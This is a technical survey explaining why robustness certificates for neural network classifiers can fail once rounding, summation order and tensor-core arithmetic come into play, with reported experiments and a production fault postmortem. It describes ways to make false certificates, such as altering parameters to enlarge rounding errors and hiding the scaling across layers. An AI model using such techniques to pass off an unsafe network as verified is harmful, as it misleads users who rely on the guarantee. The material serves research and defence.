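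The faster certifier is an unverified Python program, so it offers less assurance than the verified Dafny certifier. Murray checked the mathematics behind it in the Rocq theorem prover, taking some standard properties of spectral norms as axioms. The program's real-arithmetic core exactly reproduces the Dafny certifier's outputs on three image models, but users must still trust the Python code for anything that comparison doesn't cover.

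All of these remedies provide only theoretical soundness, which does not account for rounding when the network itself runs. Tobler and colleagues note that even the verified certifier's answers are sound only if the network also runs in real arithmetic. Murray later found certified inputs whose predictions change within the certified radius when the network runs in float32.

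## How can rounding inside the network break a proof that is correct for real numbers?

A certificate that is correct in real arithmetic can fail in deployment because rounding during execution slightly shifts every class score. When two scores are close enough, the shift can change which one is higher.

### Margins smaller than the rounding error

A single correctly rounded operation never reverses the order of two numbers, although it can make them equal. But a class score comes from many operations, and their errors can accumulate differently for different classes. Suppose a network computes two scores in float32, adding from left to right:

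A = 8 + 2⁻²¹ + 2⁻²¹  and  B = 8 + 3 × 2⁻²².

In exact arithmetic, A is larger by 2⁻²², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Just above 8, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart. Each small term in A is half that gap, so the tie rule rounds the sum back to 8 both times. The small term in B is three quarters of the gap, so that sum rounds up to 8 + 2⁻²⁰. The computed margin of A over B is therefore −2⁻²⁰, and the network predicts B.

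Let m(x) be the exact margin at an input x, let m̂(x) be the margin that the deployed network computes, and let e(x) = m̂(x) − m(x) be the rounding error. A robustness proof in real arithmetic shows that m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the region, but the deployed network is robust only if m(x′) + e(x′) > 0 for every such x′. The first condition implies the second wherever the margin is larger than the size of the error. In the example, the error was five times the margin.

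### Inputs with arbitrarily small margins

Such inputs might seem too rare to matter, but Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, prove that almost every classifier has inputs whose certified margin is as small as one likes. For an input x, let f(x) be the smallest margin of some class t anywhere within ε of x. If the network is a continuous function, f is continuous too. Suppose the network robustly classifies one input, x₊, as t and classifies another, x₋, as something else. Then f(x₊) is positive and f(x₋) is negative. Along the line from x₊ to x₋, f takes every value in between, so for any E > 0 there is a point x₀ on that line with

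0 < f(x₀) < E.

In real arithmetic the network is robust at x₀, so a sound and complete verifier must certify it. If E is smaller than the rounding error, the certificate has almost no margin.

We can find these points in the toy network from the first section, whose margin is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. If the inputs can exceed 2 and ε is 0.1, the smallest margin around a point (c, c) with c > 0 is 4.8 − 2c. This reaches zero at c = 2.4, so values of c slightly below 2.4 give correct certificates with margins arbitrarily close to zero.

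The argument doesn't prove that a false certificate exists, because the point x₀ may lie between representable numbers, and the rounding error near it may be zero or increase the margin. An attacker still has to find a representable input at which the error has the right sign and size.

### An attack on trained networks

Murray credits Jia and Rinard with first showing that rounding during execution produces false certificates. They attacked MIPVerify, the complete verifier from the previous section, on networks they had trained normally. The attacker could choose inputs but not change the network.

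The researchers trained one network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and one on CIFAR-10. Both had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the training made them resistant to adversarial inputs. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. The researchers then drew 32 certified images at random from each dataset.

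The attack on each image had three steps:

1. Darken the image until its certificate is about to fail. A search over brightness levels looked for a level that the verifier still certified although it rejected one less than 10⁻⁷ lower.
2. Find the weakest point in the region around the darkened image. The researchers asked the verifier to prove that the margin exceeded a threshold and adjusted the threshold until a proof at one value and a counterexample at another were within 10⁻⁷ of each other. The counterexample was an input with nearly the smallest margin in the region.
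3. Add random noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input, run the real network, and keep any change that lowered the margin. The search repeated this up to 1,000 times and never left the permitted region.

The third step relies on rounding errors being irregular. When the researchers changed one pixel by at most 10⁻⁶, the network's output jumped instead of changing smoothly. Every ReLU stayed on the same side of zero, so the exact function was linear over this range and the jumps came from rounding.

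They ran the attack against five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The number of images, out of 32, on which the attack refuted MIPVerify's certificate was:

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on a CPU | 2 | 16 |
| Default convolution on a CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication on a GPU | 3 | 6 |
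| Winograd algorithm on a GPU | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It worked most often on the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

The attack's 238 failures are weak evidence of safety. Jia and Rinard attribute them to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's, and to verifier timeouts, which left the second step unfinished. The solver often became extremely slow close to the boundary. In 35 cases the second step produced an input whose margin on the real network was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the attack succeeded in all 35. In 18 of them, the network misclassified the input before any noise was added. The attack also succeeded from larger margins, up to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

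The experiment does not fully separate execution rounding from verifier rounding. MIPVerify relies on a solver that has its own tolerances, so some of the 82 certificates may have been false even in real arithmetic. The researchers allowed for a verifier error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ when they set up the second step. Still, the noise search exploited fluctuations in the running network, and verifier errors would not explain why the Winograd algorithm was so much easier to attack.

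### Whether a loose bound leaves enough room

Complete verifiers are vulnerable to this attack because they certify inputs right up to the boundary, whereas incomplete verifiers usually stop earlier. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, on the same MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened images near the boundary, while MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. CROWN's lower bound on the margin is usually below the true minimum, so when the bound is positive, the true margin may be well above the rounding error.

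The size of this reserve depends on the network. If every ReLU keeps the same state throughout a region, the network is linear there, and linear bounds can match it exactly. Jia and Rinard built a small network to exploit this. All its early neurons are always active, and they feed one neuron u whose input, in real arithmetic, never rises above zero in the region. The output of u is therefore zero, and so is the class score that depends on it. The other class score is a constant 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved that u never becomes active and certified the network. In floating point, rounding could push u above 10⁻⁷, and Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed the prediction under all five implementations.

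A margin of 10⁻⁷ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the scores. The designer can hide it by multiplying both scores by 10⁷ and clipping them to between −2 and 2, which makes the scores look ordinary and enlarges the effect of rounding to the same scale. The designer can also hide the large factor by spreading it over several layers that each multiply by 10.

### An exact certifier and a rounded network

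Murray asked the same question about Lipschitz certification, which is even looser because it uses one sensitivity bound, L, for the whole input space. He tested the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified, which uses exact arithmetic, so rounding in the certifier cannot explain the results. It applies the usual Lipschitz test to the network's computed margin, m̂(x), and certifies an input x at radius ε when m̂(x) > L·ε.

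Two quantities protect such a certificate. The slack s = m̂(x) − L·ε is the amount by which x passed the test. The conservatism c is the amount by which L·ε overestimates the actual fall in the exact margin between x and a nearby input x′. Substituting both into the definition of the computed margin gives

m̂(x′) = s + c + e(x′) − e(x).

The prediction can therefore change only if the difference between the two rounding errors, e(x) − e(x′), is at least s + c. Both errors matter because the certifier starts from a margin that already includes rounding error.

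For the toy network, L is about 2.83, twice the true sensitivity of 1.41. At the largest radius that the method certifies around (0, 0), about 1.77, the slack is zero and the conservatism is at least 2.5, millions of times any float32 error. But the conservatism shrinks with the radius. At a radius of 10⁻⁷, in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, less than the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers near 5. A loose Lipschitz bound therefore offers little protection against rounding at tiny radii.

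Murray's first search looked for false certificates at any radius. It started from a test image, used a standard attack to cross the decision boundary, and then bisected the line between the two points until it found a certified input with a differently classified neighbour inside its certified radius. A final step moved outward to enlarge the radius. The tests used three classifiers, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. The search found counterexamples for all three, and Murray stopped it after collecting 30 per model. He then rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic. The same search also succeeded when the models ran in other formats:

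| Format | Unit roundoff | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In each format, the radii range from slightly below the unit roundoff to a few dozen times that value. People normally certify these models at Euclidean radii between 0.141 and 0.3. The smallest of these is about 70,000 times the largest float32 radius in the table, but only about 16 times the largest float16 radius. The float16 results also include the effect of rounding the trained weights to float16.

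For every certified test image, the second search used an attack to look for another image within the standard radius that the float32 network classified differently, which would refute the certificate. Every pixel value in both images had to be one of the 256 levels that image files normally store. The attack found no such image for the three normally trained models.

Murray then gave an adversary control of the network's parameters. The adversary altered each model so that its rounding errors became vastly larger (about a million times larger for MNIST) while its real-arithmetic behaviour stayed almost the same. The altered MNIST model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the other two lost less than two percentage points. Against these models, the same search refuted certificates at the standard radii:

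| Model | Radius | Refuted, normal training | Refuted, altered parameters | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers of false certificates may be higher, and the normal models may have some even though the search found none.

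### How much the error matters

These results support two readings. One is that execution rounding is negligible for an honestly trained float32 network at the radii people use. Murray's second search is the best evidence for this, and he accepts that a real-arithmetic certifier is sound "in this practical sense" for the models, inputs and radii he tested. Jia and Rinard's attack also fits, since they had to tune an image's brightness to within about 10⁻⁷ to make an honestly trained network fail. The loss to a user in their experiment was probably small, because an image that close to failing the check would have had an adversarial neighbour just outside the radius anyway.

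The field has mostly assumed that rounding does not invalidate these proofs. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) noted that large soundness bugs were rare, although few or none of the tools were sound under floating-point arithmetic, and suggested a benchmark to expose such problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* translated competition networks into float32 C programs and could check an existing counterexample by running the program on it. It had no similar check for a "safe" verdict, so it had to rely on the real-arithmetic verifiers.

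Borderline cases occur even without an attacker. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not when replayed on different hardware. They therefore published a second set of results that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These cases show that some verdicts depend on rounding, but not how often a certificate that someone relies on is false.

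On the other reading, a certificate should hold without a separate assumption about who trained the network. Jin and colleagues, whose attacks exploited errors as small as 10⁻¹³, argue that an adversary can systematically exploit even negligible errors. Murray's altered models are stronger evidence, because the guarantee failed for ordinary test images at ordinary radii. The certifier gave those models almost the same margins and exactly the same Lipschitz constants as the unaltered ones. Because the certifier never examines rounding errors, its output can't distinguish a model whose errors are harmless from one whose errors are dangerous.

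The evidence favours the first reading for the honestly trained float32 models tested so far, but it comes from only three small, fully connected networks and one incomplete attack. It doesn't justify treating a real-arithmetic certificate as a guarantee for a network from an untrusted source, because the certificate is then supposed to replace trust in the developer, yet whether it holds depends on parameters the developer chose. The assumption also needs to be tested separately at lower precision, where Murray's counterexamples came much closer to the standard radii.

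### Certifying a slightly larger radius

An obvious fix is to verify a slightly larger region than the one claimed. Jia and Rinard consider a user who verifies a network at ε = 0.1 but claims robustness only at 0.09999. This would probably have stopped many of their own attacks. If the margin falls by 10 per unit of distance near the edge of the region, moving inward by 10⁻⁵ restores a margin of 10⁻⁴, more than a hundred times the level below which their attack always succeeded.

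However, that calculation assumes a slope that the verifier has not established. A proof at the larger radius shows that the margin is positive there, but not how large it is within the smaller radius. Suppose the exact margin is 10⁻⁷ throughout a wide region while the rounding error varies between −10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶. The network passes the check at radius 0.1, but claiming only 0.09999, or even 0.05, leaves the margin at 10⁻⁷, which the rounding error can still exceed.

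Padding the radius also works only if the verifier was right at 0.1, and the verifier's own rounding can make it wrong. Jia and Rinard warn that the claimed radius could then differ from the true one by much more than 10⁻⁵. MIPVerify returned "not a number" on some pruned networks, which are networks with some weights removed.

A user could instead require a minimum margin, such as m(x′) > τ rather than m(x′) > 0. This is sound if τ is at least as large as every rounding error in the region, but no fixed τ works for all networks. Multiplying every score by 10⁷ multiplies the margin and the existing rounding error by roughly the same factor, but not τ. Murray's adversary increased the errors without increasing the margins, so a τ that was more than large enough for the original models could be far too small for the altered ones.

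For a Lipschitz certifier, a larger radius does guarantee a minimum margin, because raising ε by δ raises the required margin by L·δ. But the user still needs a proven limit on the particular network's rounding error to know how large δ must be. When Murray calculated worst-case limits for float32, the extra margin needed on the CIFAR-10 model averaged 1.09 times L·ε. To cover that by increasing the radius, a user would have to certify the model at roughly twice the claimed radius, instead of adding one part in ten thousand. For one model trained on handwritten characters, the same calculation gave an increase of about 8%. Both figures are upper limits, and the actual errors can be far smaller.

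## Does a proof still hold when the network runs on different hardware or software?

A proof about the real-arithmetic model depends only on the network's weights, but rounding error also depends on the hardware and software. The proof may therefore not hold on every machine that can load those weights. Jia and Rinard's attack, for example, succeeded far more often against some convolution algorithms than against others.

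### How libraries order a sum

Each neuron adds up a list of products, and a network file doesn't specify the order of the additions. Even if 32 numbers stay in the same sequence, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to place the brackets in their sum. Programmers pick an order that runs fast. Many CPUs can add eight pairs of float32 numbers with one instruction, so NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, sums 32 numbers by keeping eight running totals. Each total adds up every eighth number, and NumPy then adds the totals in pairs. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructed a similar scheme on an Apple M3 Max processor, with eight running totals inside each block of 128 numbers.

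Libraries rarely document these choices, so *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces FPRev, a tool that works out the order of additions from a library's outputs. FPRev sets every term to 1, replaces two of them with a huge number M and its negative, and runs the sum. Until M and −M cancel, rounding discards every 1 added to either of them, so the output is the number of ones that remain. Repeating the test with M and −M in other positions reveals the whole order.

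FPRev compared the order of additions on three CPUs and three GPUs. For plain sums, NumPy added numbers in the same order on every CPU, and PyTorch did so on every GPU. The order varied for matrix multiplications and dot products, because both libraries pass these operations to other software tuned for particular hardware. Network layers consist mostly of matrix products, so a verifier can't rely on the agreement found for plain sums.

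Batch size, the number of inputs a program processes together, can also change the order of additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that a GPU library usually selects a kernel, the routine that carries out an operation, by fixed rules based on the array shapes, the number format and the library version. Batch size is one of the array dimensions, so processing ten images at once instead of one can change how the library sums the scores for each image, even though the images don't affect one another mathematically.

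Other software chooses a kernel by auto-tuning, which means timing several candidates just before the run and keeping the fastest. The chosen kernel, and with it the order of operations, can therefore differ between two runs on the same machine. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) identified auto-tuning as the root cause of networks giving different outputs for the same input.

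The order of additions can also differ between runs when a kernel uses atomic additions, because threads add their partial results to a shared total as they finish, and the GPU's scheduling determines which finish first. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, studied this variation and how replacing atomic additions with deterministic methods affects performance. How often the problem affects ordinary classifiers is unclear. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* reports that some kernels use atomic additions, but Xie and colleagues found no popular library that used them for the sums they examined.

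### When single operations differ

Two machines can also get different results when they add in the same order. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c with one rounding at the end, while separate instructions round the product first. For example, let a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹) in float32. The exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. Its last term is half the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers, so rounding the product drops it under the tie rule. Separate instructions therefore return 0, while the fused instruction returns 2⁻²⁴. Both comply with IEEE 754, and the compiler usually determines which one runs.

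Machines also differ in how they treat subnormals, the nonzero numbers closest to zero. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) tested the matrix units in three generations of AMD GPUs. With float16 inputs, the first and third generations keep subnormals, but the second replaces them with zero. Multiplying 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive float16 number, by 1 gives 2⁻²⁴ on an MI100 and 0 on an MI250. If the next layer has a weight of 2¹⁵, the difference grows to about 0.002.

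A compiler may rewrite a calculation in a way that changes its rounding. When Xie and colleagues compiled a small summation program with several compiler versions and settings, the order of the additions never changed, although they suspect that it could for more complicated expressions. Compilers can also change the number format, and such a change caused a fault in a commercial AI service.

### A production fault

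Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in the software that runs its Claude language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software selects one of the likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, the models computed these probabilities in bfloat16. The chips' vector processor is built for float32, so the compiler, XLA, could save time by running some operations in float32, which a default setting allowed. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones, and the software occasionally dropped the most probable token.

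As a simplified example, suppose a program finds the highest probability and then keeps every token that reaches it. The top token has a probability of 0.601, which rounds to 0.6015625 in bfloat16. If the program computes the maximum in bfloat16 but compares in float32, 0.601 is less than 0.6015625, so the program discards the top token.

Anthropic discovered the missing tokens in December 2024 and deployed a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug. This bug sometimes made an approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It was this bug, not the precision mismatch, that degraded some users' responses that summer. Anthropic then switched to an exact routine and standardised more of the operations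 on float32.

Nobody had certified these models, but a classifier's certificate depends on the same step, picking the largest score. The original fault also came from extra precision, when float32 was mixed with the less accurate bfloat16 that the engineers had specified. *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 silent errors in software that runs language models, attributes about 19.4% of them to floating-point instability with no logical defect. Those were errors that somebody had noticed and reported, so the figure doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

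### Tensor cores

Recent GPUs run most matrix multiplications on dedicated units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. These units typically read their inputs in a low-precision format such as float16 and accumulate the results in a wider one, usually float32. A single instruction multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total c:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_k b_k.

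Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out how eleven NVIDIA GPUs compute this sum. For 16-bit inputs and a float32 result, the unit computes each product exactly. It then lines up all the terms with the largest one, cuts off any bits beyond a fixed width, and adds what remains in one step. It then cuts the result down to float32. IEEE 754 would require rounding after every addition, which takes more circuitry.

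The way GPUs add products varies between generations. Nvidia's V100 adds 4 products at a time, the A100 adds 8, and the H100 and B200 add 16. When the largest term is between 1 and 2, the V100 keeps 23 binary places after the point, the A100 keeps 24, and the H100 and B200 keep 25. AMD used a different method in each of the three generations that Khattak and colleagues tested. For float16 inputs, the MI100 adds each group of products exactly and rounds once, the MI250 adds in pairs and rounds each time, and the MI300 combines the products before it adds the running total.

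We can use these models to predict the results of three small sums. The running total starts at 1, and g = 2⁻²³ is the gap between 1 and the next float32 number.

| Unit | 1 + two products of g/2 | 1 + four products of g/4 | 1 + one product of 3g/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary float32, left to right | 1 | 1 | 1 + g |
| NVIDIA V100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1 + g | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 1 + g | 1 + g | 1 |
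| AMD MI100, MI250 and MI300 | 1 + g | 1 + g | 1 + g |

The AMD units return the correctly rounded answer in all three cases, but they can make large errors in others. In one test on the MI300, the running total was 2¹⁰ and the products were 2³⁵ and −2³⁵. The products cancel, so the answer should be 1,024. The unit returns 0 because it lines up the running total with the largest product even after the products have cancelled.

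On a V100, the result can even depend on which factors were multiplied to form a product. Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of 2⁻²³ to a product of 2.25. The unit returned 2.25 + 2⁻²² when they formed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when they formed it as 1 × 2.25. A verifier that tracks only the values of the products therefore can't predict the result.

Software changes can't remove these differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* notes that software can chain many of these instructions but can't change how a single instruction adds its terms. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) treats the products inside one instruction as unordered. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software can't make even small matrix products agree across devices.

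Manufacturers don't document this arithmetic, so researchers have to infer it from tests. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents models of ten GPU architectures built this way. Khattak and Mikaitis compared each of their models with the hardware on about ten million random inputs, but even a sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers has around 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. They learned of one special rule for extremely small products only after a user reported a mismatch between the model and the hardware. If a proof relies on one of these models, the model becomes part of the proof's trusted base.

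### A sum of 512 ones

Szász and colleagues examine what such differences mean for verification. Their hardest example is a sum of 514 terms:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, with 512 ones.

In float32, adding from left to right gives 512, because the ones add up exactly and 2²⁴ + 512 is representable. If 2²⁴ comes first, adding a 1 to it always rounds back to 2²⁴, as in the three-term sum from the first section, and subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0. If 2²⁴ comes after 256 of the ones, the remaining ones are lost to rounding and the result is 256.

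Suppose a verifier evaluates the sum from left to right with interval arithmetic. Every step is exact, so outward rounding does not widen the interval, and the result is [512, 512]. This interval contains the exact answer but not the 0 or the 256 that other orders produce. If a network misclassifies its input when this sum is 0, the verifier can correctly prove that the real-arithmetic model is safe and still miss the failure in the deployed network.

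Few orders give 0. If the computer adds one term at a time and leaves −2²⁴ until last, the result is 0 only when 2²⁴ is the first or second term, which is 2 of its 513 possible positions. Keeping eight running totals, as NumPy does for short sums, would also give 512, because each large number would be added to its total after that total's share of the ones.

### When interval bounds cover the deployed result

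Szász and colleagues prove several propositions about when such a failure can occur. They consider a sum of constants, which is enough because larger networks contain such sums. The order of summation includes both the sequence of the terms and the placement of the brackets.

Suppose a verifier evaluates the sum in one order and obtains the interval [a, b]. The first proposition guarantees that [a, b] contains the exact sum, and its proof shows that [a, b] also contains the floating-point result for that order. At each addition, the true inputs lie inside their intervals, so the sum of the lower bounds, rounded down, can't exceed the computed sum of the true inputs under any rounding rule. The same reasoning applies to the upper bounds. A verifier that uses the deployed format and order is therefore sound for that order. If an environment can use several orders, the verifier gets a valid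 lower bound by following the one that gives the smallest result.

The second proposition shows that a verifier that follows an arbitrary order of addition has no guarantee. For the order (1 + 1) + 2²⁴, interval arithmetic in float32 gives exactly 2²⁴ + 2. But (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 evaluates to 2²⁴, which is outside the interval. The researchers give similar examples for the other IEEE rounding modes.

More advanced bound propagation doesn't solve the problem. CROWN and DeepPoly track how each neuron depends on the inputs, but a sum of constants has no such dependence, so both methods reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ widens the interval at every step by a small error term proportional to the size of the numbers. Szász and colleagues show that this error term can also be too small. If the verifier adds nine ones and then 2²⁴, its lower bound is above 2²⁴ after the widening. If the deployed network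 starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, rounding discards each one, and the result is exactly 2²⁴, which is below the verifier's lower bound.

A verifier could try to find the order that gives the smallest result and use only that one. Sorting the numbers doesn't always find it. Adding 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25 in decreasing order gives 2²⁴ + 6, because each addition rounds 1.25 up to 2. Increasing order gives 2²⁴ + 4, which is smaller. For 2²⁴ and two ones, however, decreasing order gives the smaller result. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general. They cite a result by Kao and Wang (2000) that a similar problem is NP-hard, that of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error when a sum contains both positive and negative numbers. An approximate search might work well in practice, but the verifier would be unsound if the search missed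 the extreme order even once.

### Tests of ten verifier configurations

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues altered a small convolutional MNIST classifier to produce versions whose behaviour depended on the environment. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in most environments, but only 0.11% in the targeted ones. Two of the networks depended on precision, with one failing in float32 and the other in float64. Three more depended on the order of summation, and the hardest of these used the sum of 512 ones.

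The researchers ran the three order-dependent networks in eight environments. Each environment combined a software library (PyTorch or Flux, a Julia library), a CPU or a GPU, and a batch size of one or ten images. Batch size alone could trigger the failure. In PyTorch on the GPU, the easiest order-dependent network was 0.11% accurate with one image at a time and 98.11% accurate with ten.

They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A configuration passed a test if it certified none of the images.

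| What the network reacted to | Environments in which it failed | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | every one with the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest case | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder case | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, 512 ones | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

No configuration was sound on every test. When a configuration failed a test, it typically certified 94% to 97% of the images, about the same share as for the original network.

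The perfect score on the easiest case is weak evidence of practical soundness, because that network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic and any theoretically sound verifier should reject it. The other two order-dependent networks behave normally in exact arithmetic, and a verifier has to consider other orders to detect the problem. The four configurations that passed the harder case all belong to ERAN, a framework that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ. Szász and colleagues attribute these passes to luck, because either the wider intervals or the order that ERAN happened to use could have covered the bad result. About half of the possible positions for 2²⁴ in that network trigger the failure, so a verifier can easily encounter one by accident.

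In the precision test, nine configurations computed in float64 and certified a network that fails in float32. Their certificates were correct for the real-arithmetic model but wrong for a float32 deployment. The tenth configuration, β-CROWN running in float32, certified a different network that fails in both float64 and exact arithmetic, so its certificates were false even for the real-arithmetic model. The library that computes β-CROWN's bounds does not account for its own rounding errors.

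The experiment was small, with all the altered networks made from one MNIST classifier and all eight environments on one computer. None of the eight triggered the hardest case, so the claim that the verifiers failed that test depends on an order of operations the researchers never observed. They also acknowledge that the very large weights in their networks are easy to spot, and propose no practically sound verifier.

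### How many environments a proof should cover

Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect the hardest case. They describe deployments as inherently stochastic, and say that a practically sound verifier should be prepared for every order of addition because it is very difficult to list the ones a complex environment might use. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) lend some support to this view in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, which shows that changing only the order of additions can make a classifier mislabel an unaltered input. However, their method for finding such orders assumes that every order is possible, and a real library uses far fewer.

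The evidence that the order varies randomly is weaker than the evidence that it varies between environments. Xie and colleagues could recover fixed orders from popular libraries, and many GPU libraries choose their kernels by fixed rules. A classifier that always runs on the same hardware and software with the same batch size may therefore be deterministic. But the eight environments show that the order can change with the library, the processor and the batch size. Outside verification, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and type of GPUs could change a language model's accuracy by up to 9% in bfloat16.

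Most of these differences won't change a classifier's answer. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that a numerical difference is harmless while the margin is large and shows only when it changes the leading class. But a certificate needs a large margin at every point in the region.

A developer could instead verify the network for one named environment and follow its exact order of operations, as the first proposition allows. The certificate would no longer apply if an update or a different batch size changed that order. Deterministic kernels can keep the order the same from run to run, but *CertiSum* (2026) points out that two implementations can still disagree if each fixes a different order. The main alternative is an error bound that holds for every order, which is somewhat less precise but avoids the search for the order that gives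 the most extreme result.

On tensor cores, a verifier that follows the hardware's order of addition can still miss the hardware's result, because the propositions assume that the machine adds two numbers at a time and rounds according to IEEE 754. In the MI300 example, ordinary interval arithmetic that adds the products first gives exactly 1,024, while the hardware returns 0. To cover that result, the verifier also needs to model how the unit aligns and truncates its terms.

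## Why do formally verified systems fail outside their models?

A proof about a neural network can fail in deployment because the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Researchers have also found serious faults in compilers, protocols and data stores whose correctness proofs contained no known error. Each case involved an idealisation gap, a difference between the model in the proof and the system that ran.

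### What a proof can establish about a machine

Brian Cantwell Smith set out the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which begins with a false alarm in October 1960. An American radar station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

According to Smith, every program works on a model of its surroundings, and every model leaves something out. A correctness proof shows only that the program agrees with a specification, which is also a description based on some model. If the specification of a radar system omits the moon, a program can satisfy it and still raise a false alarm when it detects the moon. No proof can show that either description fits the world, because the world is not a formal object. Smith therefore preferred to call what such proofs establish "relative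 consistency" rather than "correctness".

James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that deduction can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. To deduce what a physical computer will do, we need premises about it, such as "after an ADD instruction, the register holds the sum of the two inputs". This is true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a physical one it is a prediction, which tests can support without proving. Fetzer concluded that verification could not fully guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

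A proof's premises about computer arithmetic can easily be wrong. The premise that an ADD instruction returns the exact sum is false for float32, which rounds the result, and even the standard model of rounding error doesn't hold for tensor cores.

Fetzer's article angered many computer scientists. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, pointed out that program verification was already forty years old and traced it to small programs that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each proved correct. *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer, accused him of misrepresenting the field's purpose as providing an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, argued that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, so any program, even one running on real hardware, can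 be verified against a specification that is trivially true. This defeats the literal claim that no program can be verified, but only with a specification that places no constraint on the machine.

In one exchange with his critics, Fetzer replied that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone suggests, since both can accept that the program meets its specification if the machine behaves as the premises state. The practical question is which premises fail, and how often.

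### Where the gaps lie

A proof's practical meaning depends on its trusted base, the unproved assumptions, tools and hardware behind it. Gaps can arise in four places, and neural network verification has examples of each:

| Where the gap lies | What has to be true | Example from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The proved property is the one that users need | A network can be robust around an image that it misclassifies |
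| Model of the environment | Hardware, operating system and network behave as modelled | The proof uses exact sums, but the hardware rounds them |
| Step from model to code | The program that runs matches the one in the proof | A compiler changes the number format |
| Tools | The verifier accepts only what it has proved | auto_LiRPA computed wrong bounds for pooling layers |

### Properties missing from the specification

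Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof about the consistency of those copies. In more than eight months of testing and reading code, they found 16 bugs, two of them in specifications.

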